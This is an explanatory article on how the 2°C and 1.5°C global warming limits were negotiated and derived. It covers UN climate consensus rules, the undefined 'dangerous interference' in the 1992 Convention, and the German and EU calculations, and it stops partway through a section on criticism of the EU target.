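# The 2°C and 1.5°C Climate Limits as Negotiated Levels of Tolerable Global Risk

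## What a global warming limit is and how the climate talks decide

A global warming limit is a ceiling that governments set on the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature since before industrialisation. The two main limits in international climate policy are 2°C and 1.5°C. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly 200 states agreed to hold the rise "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

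It is surprising that these states agreed on one number for how much danger to tolerate, because they neither cause it nor suffer from it equally. Some grew rich on coal and oil and can afford sea walls. Others sit on coral atolls a couple of metres above the water and have burned hardly any fuel. People concerned with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) study the case because they also need a way for those who create a risk and those exposed to it to agree on how much is tolerable.

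### What the number measures

The global warming level is the rise in average surface temperature above a pre-industrial baseline, usually the average for 1850 to 1900. Scientists use those years mainly because enough temperature records survive from them. A different baseline or averaging period would change the result slightly. MIT Climate Portal's *Why did the IPCC choose 2° C as the goal* puts the 1850 to 1900 average at about 13.7°C. Present-day readings come from weather stations and satellites.

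A 2°C change is large for a planetary average, even though the temperature in one place can change that much from one afternoon to the next. Over the few hundred thousand years in which humans have existed, only about 5°C separated the great ice ages from the warmest periods between them, and the present climate is already near the warm end of that range.

People experience warming through local effects, such as a failed rainy season for a farmer or a dead reef for a fishing village. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) reports that in 1990 the Stockholm Environment Institute suggested governments might instead cap sea level rise or the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Temperature became the standard measure partly because it is the simplest guide to the rest, as The Conversation explains. Most local harms get worse as the global average rises, so the average can indicate their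 overall severity, though not who is hurt. At 1.5°C few coral reefs will escape damage, while at 2°C virtually all tropical reefs face severe risk. Stopping at 1.5°C would also slow sea level rise by roughly 30%.

There is also no obvious point at which to set a limit on warming. Warming of 1.5°C does real damage, 2°C does more, and 2.5°C would do more again, so every tenth of a degree counts. There may be thresholds beyond which the damage rises abruptly. The Conversation mentions research suggesting that the West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse even at current levels of warming. But nobody can say exactly where these thresholds are, and governments cannot derive a limit from temperature measurements alone, so they have to decide how much harm to accept.

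### Acceptable and tolerable risk

In decisions of this kind, safety regulators call a risk acceptable if it needs no further reduction, and tolerable if people put up with it for some benefit while keeping it under review.

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour allows a tolerable risk. Cars kill pedestrians at that speed, and the road authority knows this, but it allows the speed because people need to get to work. It monitors casualties and can lower the limit if there are too many. The risk of lightning striking a car is acceptable, because no one asks the authority to reduce it.

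Richard Betts, a scientist at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, has compared the 2°C limit to a speed limit. In a passage quoted by Carbon Brief, he points out that the danger at any speed depends on many factors, and that a separate limit for every circumstance would be "too complicated and unworkable". So authorities use judgement and experience to set a simple general limit that balances the advantages and disadvantages of speed for road users as a whole. The comparison explains well why one number can cover thousands of different cases, and why a limit can be worth having even though driving just under it is not safe.

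Comparing the climate limit to a speed limit makes it seem fairer and easier to enforce than it is. Most people endangered by traffic also travel by road, and they can vote out the government that sets the speed limit. But a resident of an atoll benefits little from a distant country's power stations and has no vote there. On enforcement, Maria Ivanova, a scholar of global governance who also likens the climate limit to a speed limit, told MIT Climate Portal that the Paris Agreement is binding but that there is "no global police" and no court to penalise a country that fails to keep its promises.

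With no authority above them, states have to set the limit for themselves, and a good deal then depends on the procedure.

### The Convention and its missing voting rule

The climate talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change ("the Convention"), which governments signed at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It commits them to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define "dangerous" numerically. Since 1995, its members have met every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. These meetings produced the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

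The COP decides by consensus, although nobody designed it that way. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces the practice to a dispute before the first session. Officials had drafted rules of procedure modelled on those of earlier environmental treaties, and draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, once every effort at consensus had failed. Oil exporters, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, insisted that there should be no such vote on matters of substance. Lobbyists from the United States with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them so openly, passing notes to delegates during plenary meetings, that the Argentine chair, Raúl Estrada Oyuela, banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

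The oil exporters had some help from the United States and France, which wanted decisions about money to require consensus because developing countries would otherwise always have outvoted the donors.

The parties have never agreed on a voting rule. At every session they apply the draft rules of procedure except rule 42, on voting, an arrangement that UNFCCC, the Convention's secretariat, recorded soon after the first COP. Adopting a voting rule would itself take consensus, as Grist points out, so any state can block it. In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed adding a voting rule to the Convention by amendment, which requires only a three-quarters majority. Each government would then have had to ratify the amendment, so the rule might have applied to some states but not others. The proposal never gathered enough support.

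### How much of a veto consensus gives

By UN custom, consensus means that nobody states an objection, though no text defines it. The president bangs the gavel and declares, "I hear no objections, it is so decided." On a strict reading, this gives each of the Convention's 198 parties a veto. In practice, a good deal depends on who is presiding. In 2009, opposition from six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord. The following year in Cancún, Bolivia objected alone, and the Mexican president of the COP, Patricia Espinosa, overruled it on the ground that consensus does not mean unanimity. The number of objectors does not explain the different outcomes. In Doha in 2012, the chair ignored Russia's request for the floor, which Belarus and Ukraine supported, but in Katowice in 2018, three objecting states, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States, blocked a text.

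The temperature limits passed in this rough way. The COP adopted the Cancún Agreements, which brought 2°C into a formal decision, over Bolivia's objection. In Paris in 2015, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging that Nicaragua had asked to speak. It is fair to describe the outcome as nearly 200 states agreeing, though this slightly overstates the consensus in the last few minutes.

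Depledge reports that small groups of objectors have led the parties to abandon, dilute or postpone countless decisions, and she quotes a Bangladeshi delegate's complaint about "lowest common denominator" results. She also grants that the parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and their rulebooks without a voting rule. Consensus has one advantage over voting when the parties set a limit on shared danger, because a state that did not object to the limit cannot later say that the others outvoted it.

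States that want stronger action can also use the veto. At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish and Australian presidencies proposed an "Antalya pact" as the cover decision, the non-binding political statement that sums up a session. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft acknowledged a projected overshoot of 1.5°C (warming that passes that level and later falls back below it) and did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others wanted a stronger text and objected, so the pact has no standing.

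Accounts differ on who was responsible for the pact's collapse. Dinakar (2026), in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*, reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed any language on moving away from oil, gas and coal, while India and China were willing to accept the draft despite their reservations. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the Europeans, who had threatened to walk out. The two accounts are compatible because, under consensus, any party that prefers no text to the one on the table can block it, whether it finds the text too strong or too weak. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the closing plenary still adopted many other items, most of them modest.

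### The scientists' panel

Governments get their science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. The IPCC has hundreds of scientists assess what published, peer-reviewed research supports, and runs no experiments itself. Government delegates then review the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists and approve the wording. Governments can use this process to weaken sentences they dislike, but it also makes the summary awkward for them to disown, since their own delegates agreed to it.

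Governments chose both limits, although people often assume that the IPCC did. The IPCC can report how many reefs die at 2°C, but governments decide whether that is too many, and what they stand to lose varies greatly from country to country.

### Who sits at the table

States negotiate mostly in groups. UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* counts 16 official ones, of which a few matter most for the temperature limits.

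The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) has brought together small island and low-lying coastal countries since 1990 and now has 39 members. They emit very little greenhouse gas. Several could lose their territory, and their entire populations would then need somewhere else to live. The least developed countries are a group of about 45 of the world's poorest, some of which also belong to AOSIS. They too are more exposed to climate change than responsible for it, and they put much of their effort into securing money to adapt. Governments promised at COP30 in 2025 to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline for the tripling.

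The European Union negotiates as a bloc of 27. It was the first political body to back 2°C, in 1996, and in Antalya it refused to endorse a text that left out fossil fuels. It is also a large emitter that poorer countries expect to pay, and it is less enthusiastic about paying. Dinakar reports that the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called talks on new climate finance "dead in the water" before many delegates had arrived.

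The Arab Group of 22 countries, led by Saudi Arabia, is on the other side of the fossil fuel argument. Its big producers have export income at stake. In *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, Vasilopoulos reports the Saudi negotiator's argument in Antalya that Arab nations have contributed less than 2 per cent of historical emissions, so wealthy industrial countries should bear the main responsibility. The figure is the negotiator's own, and national accounts normally assign emissions to the country that burns the fuel, so oil that Saudi Arabia sells abroad would not count towards its total.

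The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group of about 25 states including China, India, Indonesia and Iran, press the point about history even harder. They want room to develop, and they see a global limit as a fixed quantity of emissions that others have mostly used up. "Whose emissions?" India asked on the group's behalf in Antalya.

The United States is the largest historical emitter and the second-largest today, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Any scheme that charged countries for past emissions would cost it the most. But it is leaving the climate agreements. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and a month later it gave notice that it would also quit the Convention. The United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026), gives the departure date as 27 February 2027. Until then the United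 States keeps a party's right to object, but Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* reports that it sent no delegation to Antalya.

These groups overlap and don't divide neatly into polluters and victims. UNFCCC's *List of Negotiating Groups* lists Saudi Arabia under both the Arab States and the Like-Minded, and Bangladesh under both the Like-Minded and the least developed countries. The Comoros, a small archipelago off East Africa, belongs to AOSIS, the least developed countries and the Arab States, so it is grouped with both the islands that want warming kept as low as possible and the bloc that resists naming oil.

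The main dates in the history of the two limits are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Governments sign the Convention in Rio de Janeiro |
| 1996 | EU environment ministers declare that warming should not exceed 2°C |
| 2009 | COP15 in Copenhagen ends without a binding treaty; AOSIS calls for 1.5°C |
| 2010 | COP16 in Cancún adopts the 2°C limit and agrees to review 1.5°C |
| 2015 | COP21 adopts the Paris Agreement, with both figures in its temperature goal |
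| 2018 | The IPCC publishes its special report on 1.5°C |
| 2026 | COP31 in Antalya ends without a cover decision |

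## Dangerous interference: the limit the 1992 Convention left undefined

Article 2 of the Convention sets the treaty's objective in two sentences, neither of which contains a number. Governments are to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" ("anthropogenic" means caused by people). They should reach that level within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, keeps food production safe and allows economic development to continue sustainably.

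A concentration is the amount of a gas in the air, while emissions are what people add each year. Steady emissions still raise the concentration, just as a tap running at a steady rate still fills a bath. The IPCC estimated in 1990 that holding carbon dioxide at that year's concentration would require cutting emissions by 60 per cent or more. Politicians confused the two early on. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a history by the climate scientist Oppenheimer and the lawyer Petsonk, describes a 1986 letter in which American senators asked their environment agency about stabilising emissions. One of them, John Chafee, meant concentrations, as his other writing shows. The mix-up complicated climate policy until the Convention's adoption and beyond.

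The conditions about ecosystems, food and development apply to the time frame, so Article 2 covers the speed of warming as well as its eventual extent. A forest may be able to shift its range over several centuries but not over several decades. The condition about development can support opposite conclusions, since an island government can argue that fast warming would ruin its economy and a coal exporter can argue the same about fast emission cuts.

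Everything else depends on the word "dangerous", but Article 2 does not specify who has to be in danger, or how bad or how likely the harm must be.

### From "tolerable" to "dangerous"

The idea of a limit came from scientists. After a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, two UN agencies and an international council of scientific unions set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Its experts reasoned that people and nature cope better with slow change than with fast change, and that nature is much less able to adjust. They proposed a tolerable warming rate of 0.1°C per decade, based on how they expected forests to respond to warming and coastlines to rising seas. Later work added limits of 1°C and 2°C on total warming.

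The Dutch government took this work seriously. It thought disastrous climate change was plausible and worried most about the effects on farming in developing countries and on natural ecosystems. At a conference of ministers in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, in November 1989, it proposed stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would keep climate change within "tolerable limits". Most negotiators accepted the idea. Some also wanted a guarantee that economies would not suffer, and the conference added one.

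The eighth paragraph of the United Nations' text of the *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* (1989) is recognisably a draft of Article 2 of the Convention. It includes the same references to a time frame, ecosystems and food, and it asks for economic activity to develop in a "sustainable and environmentally sound manner", though the Convention omits the words "environmentally sound".

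The word "tolerable" was also dropped. A year after Noordwijk, at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva, governments declared that greenhouse gas concentrations should stay low enough to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with climate". Oppenheimer and Petsonk credit Austria with getting a long-term objective into that declaration. Austrian diplomats were proud of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but they knew that neither it nor its 1987 Montreal Protocol contained a measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere, and did not want to repeat the omission. They could also move faster than the Dutch, who had to coordinate with the rest of the European Community.

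In 1991 Austria proposed a stricter treaty objective than the one finally adopted, a concentration that "minimizes risks to ecosystems". This would have meant reducing those risks as far as possible, whereas preventing danger allows any amount of harm that falls short of danger. The change from "tolerable" to "dangerous" also matters. Calling a risk tolerable raises the question of who is tolerating it, while "dangerous" sounds more like a property of the climate that scientists could measure.

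### Two kinds of target in one treaty

A different type of target already existed. In 1988, participants at a conference in Toronto called on industrial countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. They based the figure on what looked politically and economically feasible. Their model was the Montreal Protocol, under which governments first froze production of ozone-depleting chemicals and then cut it by half. People at the time understood that those steps were scientifically rather arbitrary. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling ozone-depleting gases would have required an immediate 85 per cent cut. But the Protocol's targets were achievable, and governments later tightened them.

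A target based on harm starts from the damage to avoid and works back to the emissions that would avoid it, however difficult that is, while a target based on feasibility starts from what governments can deliver. The Convention contains both kinds but does not connect them. Article 2 is about harm. Article 4, in the Toronto tradition, has industrial countries "aim" to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, a target that nobody derived from any level of danger.

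Negotiators bargained even over the word "aim". Robert Reinstein, the chief American negotiator, recalls in ADST's archive of diplomats' oral histories that the Germans wanted "aim" or "goal" in place of "guideline". He says the American energy secretary thought "goal" was too close to "target" but could accept "aim", because it is possible to aim at a target and miss.

### What the missing definition made possible

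Negotiators finished the Convention in about 15 months. Reinstein remembers the chair bringing down the gavel on the whole text while the Kuwaiti delegation was still waving its sign to speak. The treaty had 165 signatories by June 1993, according to the United Nations, and came into force in March 1994. Reinstein says that the first three countries to ratify were small island states and that the fourth was the United States, whose negotiators had told the other delegations that it had the world's largest coal reserves and would not walk away from them. Probably no number for "dangerous" would have been acceptable to all four that year. Reinstein had counted likely Senate votes state by state and concluded that no treaty with an emissions target could get the 67 it needed. Anyone could have calculated such a target from a figure in Article 2.

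The Convention set no numerical limit, and it also did not settle what counts as dangerous. Some negotiators had wanted to define danger purely in economic terms, but Reinstein told Oppenheimer and Petsonk that the others kept a calculation of costs, including the costs of adapting, out of Article 2. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky reads the article differently, as neutral between preventing climate change and adapting to it, so a change people could adapt to might count as harmless. Oppenheimer and Petsonk conclude that the parties' intention is unclear. That seems right, and the parties probably could not have agreed without this ambiguity.

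But an undefined objective gives little guidance on how much to cut emissions, and by the early 2000s several governments and research groups were trying to define it. The formal talks made no progress. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and China objected to anything that might lead to caps on their emissions. The United States called the discussion "premature". Neither the declaration from the 2002 COP in Delhi nor the decisions of the 2003 COP in Milan mention Article 2.

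The developing countries had good reason to be wary. The Kyoto Protocol bound only industrial countries, but greenhouse gas concentrations cannot stabilise while emissions from large developing countries keep growing. Defining a dangerous level would therefore have raised the question of their share of the effort. Reinstein says he planned for this by writing into Article 4 that reviews of the industrial countries' commitments should continue until the parties met the Convention's objective. He describes this as a "hook" to bring in China, India and Brazil, and claims that those countries noticed only after 1995. This is one participant's somewhat self-congratulatory recollection, but he is right that stabilising concentrations requires limiting those countries' emissions.

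The research gave the American objection some support. According to the published abstract of *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, specific examples of dangerous change suggested limits anywhere from 1°C to 4°C. But greenhouse gases accumulate, so each year of delay made some of the lower limits harder to meet.

### Why science cannot settle it alone

More research would have narrowed that range without producing an answer. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC called decisions about what is dangerous "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". Calling an estimated loss dangerous means judging it bad enough that governments must prevent it, and two people who agree on every estimate can still disagree about that.

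Calling a bridge dangerous involves a value judgement, but engineers can make it without consulting a philosopher because everybody already agrees on what the bridge is for and that it should not kill people. People do dispute the value judgement involved in calling a change in the climate dangerous. Oppenheimer (2005), in *Defining Dangerous Anthropogenic Interference*, argues that any reading of Article 2 will have to draw on psychology, law and ethics as well as natural science.

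A natural threshold, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses, can be too uncertain to supply the limit. In the early 2000s, estimates of the warming around Antarctica that would destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet ranged from about 2°C to about 10°C above 1990, and the start of the collapse might have been a century or several millennia away. Research does not always narrow such ranges, and it can move towards a wrong answer for years. *Defining dangerous anthropogenic interference* calls this "negative learning" and recommends precaution based on current knowledge of the ice sheets.

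Even a known threshold would not be enough to settle what counts as dangerous. Coral reefs come close to having such a threshold, and mass bleaching was already under way when Oppenheimer and Petsonk wrote. Yet they doubted that governments would agree to define danger by reefs, because the economic losses fall mainly on tourism and fishing in certain places. An ice sheet's collapse would harm far more people, but it is less certain and further off. Some people find it easier to agree on a large, irreversible harm and others on a certain, near-term one, and few of the proposed dangers fit both descriptions.

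### An atoll and a cold continent

Scientists from two countries could agree on the impacts of 2°C of warming while their governments disagreed about whether it was dangerous. On an atoll, the sea would get into the wells and the reef that breaks the waves would be dying. Residents would have no higher ground to move to, and the state might eventually lose its territory. In a large, cold, continental country, some farmers would get a longer growing season and heating bills would fall. Permafrost would thaw under the roads and forests would burn more often, but the government could afford repairs and would have plenty of land. The IPCC wrote in 2001 that the basis for deciding what is dangerous varies among regions with the local impacts and the capacity to adapt.

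The continental government would presumably also call the loss of its whole territory dangerous, but the two governments disagree about whether a catastrophe for one small country makes the interference dangerous under a treaty that covers everyone. If the parties add up the damage worldwide, the atoll's loss adds very little to the total, because its population and economy are so small. If they go by the worst-off member, the limit depends on what the atoll can withstand, and everyone else pays to meet it. The choice between these rules can't be settled by measurement. The small islands have argued for the second since before the Convention existed.

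The example exaggerates the split. The cold country buys food and sells goods abroad, so it is also exposed to climate damage in other countries. With enough warming, it too would suffer badly. The value judgement matters most at intermediate levels of warming, which are ruinous for some countries and manageable for others, and the proposed limits fall in this range.

### The reasons for concern

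The IPCC regards defining "dangerous" as outside its legal remit. In 2001 it found a way to help without doing so, by sorting the risks into five "reasons for concern":

- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
- extreme weather, such as droughts and floods
- the uneven distribution of harm, such as the loss of small islands
- total harm worldwide, such as more people short of food or water
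- large-scale and abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

The panel drew these as five columns against a temperature scale, and each column's colour deepens as the risk grows. According to the IPCC's caption for the current version, white means that no impact can be detected and attributed to climate change, and yellow means that one can. The step to the highest level depends largely on whether the harm is irreversible and whether people have reached the limits of adaptation.

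The atoll's delegate can look at the columns for threatened systems and distribution, and the continental delegate at the one for total harm. Each can see the temperature at which the risk they care about becomes serious, and no line runs across all five columns to mark where danger begins. Oppenheimer and Petsonk call the scheme a watershed. Experts still have to judge where "moderate" risk becomes "high", and the diagram assumes little or no adaptation, which suits the atoll better than a rich country. But these judgements are visible, and a government that rejects them can still use the underlying evidence.

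The colours have since shifted to lower temperatures. In 2001 the panel showed the risk of large-scale abrupt changes as very low for the first few degrees of warming. In the IPCC's sixth and latest full assessment, as summarised in the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, that risk becomes moderate between 0.7°C and 1°C above pre-industrial levels, which the world has already passed, and high between 1.5°C and 2.5°C. It becomes very high between 2.5°C and 4°C, though the panel has low confidence in that range because sea level rise is very uncertain at higher temperatures. A government that decided in 2001 to avoid any high risk of abrupt change would therefore need a much lower limit today, even if its values had not changed.

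All these boundaries are ranges, so a government can only have some chance of staying on the right side of them. Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider built on this in 2004 by treating danger as a probability. The IPCC (2007) cites their work as showing that the limit people choose depends on both scientific uncertainty and which risks they find acceptable. Suppose a government decides that 3°C is dangerous, and its scientists estimate that a certain greenhouse gas concentration carries a one in five chance of exceeding it. Whether that concentration satisfies Article 2 depends on whether one in five is too high. The government has to make that judgment, as well as deciding which temperature is dangerous.

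## The guardrail: how the number two degrees was derived

A government that wants to keep the odds of dangerous warming low first needs a temperature above which warming counts as dangerous. The people who proposed 2°C between the 1970s and the 1990s mostly treated it as a guardrail, a limit that separates tolerable outcomes from those that should be avoided regardless of costs and benefits. A guardrail on a mountain road lets drivers take any line on the safe side, and the engineer who installs it doesn't have to work out the best one.

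### Working back from the harm

Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, in *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999), explain how to get from such a limit to emissions. Most climate studies run forwards. Researchers assume how population and the economy will grow, estimate the emissions, and then calculate the warming and the damage. The trouble is that none of the futures they started with may turn out to be acceptable. The tolerable windows method runs backwards:

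1. Decide which harms to people and nature are intolerable.
2. Work out which changes in climate would avoid all of them. These changes make up the "window".
3. Calculate which greenhouse gas concentrations keep the climate inside the window.
4. Calculate which emission paths lead to those concentrations.

Governments divide the cuts among countries afterwards. The method rules out any emissions path that causes even one of the intolerable harms, however cheap it is. Many paths may remain, and governments can choose among them based on cost or fairness. They can also limit costs. When the IPCC illustrated the method in 2001, it ruled out cutting emissions by more than 4 per cent a year, assuming that faster cuts would be too damaging economically. If no path meets the limits on both harm and cost, governments have to loosen one of them.

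Setting limits involves value judgments from the first step. A few limits correspond to natural thresholds, such as the point at which a major Atlantic current would break down. Others are conventions, like the rule that a country is short of water if it has less than 1,000 cubic metres per person per year. Limits are hardest to set where harm grows smoothly, as with the spread of malaria, so someone has to choose a cutoff. The cutoff can be a probability. Petschel-Held and colleagues mention Dutch law, which entitles citizens to protection from a once-in-a-hundred-years flood but not from the most extreme floods.

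They also admit that a fixed limit is hard to reconcile with economic theory. Someone who weighs every cost against every benefit would accept a hard limit only if damage rose sharply at that point, and nobody can reliably say where such a point lies. They defend the limit by arguing that people often settle for an option that is good enough. Governments agreed to curb sulphur dioxide and ozone-depleting gases, for instance, without first calculating the ideal amount of either.

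### Nordhaus and the natural range

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, first suggested 2°C in a 1975 paper, which he followed with another in 1977. In a passage quoted in *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010), he reasoned that the climate was already near the warm end of its natural range, so another 2°C or 3°C would make it warmer than at any time in the last several hundred thousand years. He thought that, as a first approximation, people should keep the effect of carbon dioxide within the natural range.

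He gave no data or references for this, and he called his method of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory". He also measured warming from the temperature of the 1970s rather than the pre-industrial average, so his 2°C limit was slightly higher than today's. The standard he worked with was a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, which he assumed would cause about 2°C of warming. By 2010, when Carlo Jaeger asked him about the temperature limit, he had forgotten proposing it and had long since moved on to calculating an economically optimal amount of warming.

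An ice core from Vostok in Antarctica later supported his history. In the past 100,000 years, and probably for much longer, global temperatures have hardly ever been much more than 2°C above those of about 1800. But Jaeger and Jaeger point out that the natural range includes a Europe under ice, sea levels that moved by more than 100 metres, and temperature changes in Greenland of up to 16°C within decades, so the argument doesn't show that everything inside the range is tolerable. It does give a reason to be wary of leaving the range at the warm end, where the recent past offers no guide to what would happen.

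### Two limits in 1990

The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which had proposed a tolerable rate of warming, took the next step. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, trace the idea of 2°C as an international ceiling to the group's 1987 conference in Bellagio, Italy. The group's 1990 report, by Rijsberman and Swart, gave two figures based on damage to ecosystems. Warming beyond 1°C "may elicit rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" (quoted by Carbon Brief), meaning damage out of proportion to the extra warming. Rijsberman and Swart expected the risk of grave damage to climb rapidly beyond 2°C.

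The 2°C figure was therefore the looser of two limits, and the report did not treat warming below it as harmless. Politicians took up the looser limit, probably in part because the world had already warmed by about 0.7°C by 1995 and was close to the stricter one.

In 1991 Swart and Pier Vellinga used 2°C as the threshold of dangerous warming in a traffic-light scheme. Cointe and colleagues regard this choice, like Nordhaus's, as a more or less arbitrary illustration of how a long-term limit might work. The coloured columns in which the IPCC later presented its reasons for concern developed from this scheme.

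### The German calculation

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) gave the fullest derivation in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement it prepared for the first COP, in Berlin. In *Targets in International Climate Policy* (2022), Otto and Held, who interviewed the physicist and council member Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, report that he had opened the discussion in 1993.

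The council started from two principles. One was the "preservation of Creation", which it took to mean keeping the planet within the range of temperatures that had shaped present-day ecosystems. The warmest of these came in the Eem, the warm period before the last ice age. The rest is addition and subtraction:

| Step | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Warmest global average in the Eem | 16.1°C |
| Margin added by the council | 0.5°C |
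| Upper limit | 16.6°C |
| Global average in 1995 | 15.3°C |
| Warming still tolerable in 1995 | 1.3°C |
| Warming before 1995 | 0.7°C |
| Limit above the pre-industrial average | 2.0°C |

The council gave a figure of 1.3°C and never wrote "2°C". Jaeger and Jaeger add the 0.7°C to reach 2°C, and Petschel-Held and colleagues get the same total by using a pre-industrial average of 14.6°C.

Without the extra 0.5°C, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.5°C. The council did not base this margin on a measurement and said only that it wanted to draw the range as generously as possible. Unlike an engineer's safety margin, this one made the limit looser. The council did this deliberately to avoid overstating what climate policy had to achieve, and it described the emission cuts it derived as a minimum. Its limit was closer to the most warming it could defend than to an amount it recommended.

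The absolute temperatures are uncertain too. A pre-industrial average of 14.6°C is almost a degree above the 13.7°C that the MIT Climate Portal gives for 1850 to 1900. Scientists know changes in the global average much better than the average itself, so the subtraction is valid only if the figures for the Eem and for 1995 are on the same scale.

### What the 5 per cent meant

The council's other principle was to avoid unreasonable costs, and it set the limit at 5 per cent of gross world product. The council used this figure to limit the speed of warming, not to set the temperature ceiling.

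The 5 per cent covers climate damage and the cost of adapting, but not the cost of cutting emissions. Economists thought at the time that losses of 3 to 5 per cent a year for decades would seriously disrupt society. For comparison, the council noted that West Germany was transferring about 5 per cent of national product to the East each year. Petschel-Held and colleagues say this had brought the country close to the limit of what it could afford.

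To turn money into a rate of warming, the council took published estimates that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost about 1 to 2 per cent of world product. The warming in that scenario ran at roughly 0.2°C per decade. Since the estimates left out droughts, floods and storms, the council judged that the true cost at that speed might well reach 5 per cent, and made 0.2°C per decade the maximum. It also assumed that nature would adapt less and less well as the temperature neared the ceiling. Over the last degree, the permitted speed therefore falls:

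permitted rate = 0.2 × √(16.6 − T)

Here T is the global average temperature in °C and the rate is in °C per decade. The permitted rate of warming is only 0.1°C per decade when T is a quarter of a degree below the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling.

The council called its assumptions about cost an "educated guess". It said that ecosystems probably have trouble adapting to warming faster than 0.1°C per decade, half the rate it permitted. It also acknowledged that an average loss of 5 per cent worldwide would mean far heavier losses in some places, naming Bangladesh and the island states, but a guardrail based on that average still permits those losses.

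The council worked back from the window and found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall almost to zero over several centuries. It compared two routes. If emissions kept growing on trend, the climate would reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years, and emissions would then have to drop by about 40 per cent within a few years. Alternatively, after a transition of about five years, the world could cut emissions by just under 1 per cent a year until 2155 and more slowly after that. Delaying the cuts, as in the first route, would allow only 2 per cent more carbon dioxide over 200 years than the second. The council could not have found this from a temperature limit alone. Two years later, WBGU (1997) was calling its ecological, economic, social and legal limits *Leitplanken*, the German word for crash barriers.

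### The EU's two numbers

In 1996 the EU's environment ministers declared that warming should not exceed 2°C, citing the "serious risk" and especially the speed of the change. In the same sentence, which Cointe and colleagues reproduce, the ministers said that concentrations "lower than 550 ppm CO2" (parts per million) should "therefore" guide efforts to cut emissions. They thus presented the concentration limit as following from the temperature limit, a claim that can be checked.

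Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by about the same amount. Scientists call this amount the climate sensitivity, S. Starting from a pre-industrial concentration of 280 ppm, the eventual warming at a concentration C is:

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

At 550 ppm the logarithm is 0.97, just short of one doubling. For decades most estimates of S have run from 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with a best guess of 2.5°C to 3°C. The table applies the formula across that range:

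| Climate sensitivity (S) | Eventual warming at 550 ppm | Concentration that gives 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C | about 705 ppm |
| 2°C | 1.9°C | about 560 ppm |
| 2.5°C | 2.4°C | about 490 ppm |
| 3°C | 2.9°C | about 445 ppm |
| 4.5°C | 4.4°C | about 380 ppm |

The ministers' two numbers are consistent only if S is about 2°C, near the bottom of the range. If S is 3°C, the concentration could stabilize just under 550 ppm and warming would still exceed the limit by almost a degree. Other greenhouse gases, such as methane, would add to that warming. The phrase "lower than" allows for a stricter target, but 550 ppm is a poor guide if it may be 100 ppm too high.

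The German council's window did not support 550 ppm either, because in the model that Petschel-Held and colleagues use for it, carbon dioxide eventually has to settle at 429 ppm. The 550 figure probably came from habit, since it is roughly twice the pre-industrial level and climate modellers had long used a doubling to compare their models. Nordhaus had equated a doubling with 2°C twenty years earlier. By 2001 the IPCC put the carbon dioxide level for 2°C at roughly 450 ppm.

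The EU said little more about the limit for nearly ten years. In March 2005 its heads of government reaffirmed 2°C and tied it to the Convention's objective. The EU also began to present the likelihood of staying below 2°C at a range of concentrations, which was a clear improvement on a single figure. It raised the limit in the Convention's talks in 2006 and 2007, but Cointe and colleagues report that only AOSIS took up the number, and did so to argue that 2°C was too high.

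Another EU document from 2005, which Jaeger and Jaeger quote, says that ministers chose 2°C in 1996 "on the basis of" the IPCC's second assessment, but the IPCC had never recommended the limit.

### Tol's attack and the replies

In *Europe's long-term climate target*, Tol (2007) accused the EU of "inadequate methods, sloppy reasoning, and selective citation" from a very narrow set of studies. The 550 ppm figure alone partly supports the charge of sloppiness.

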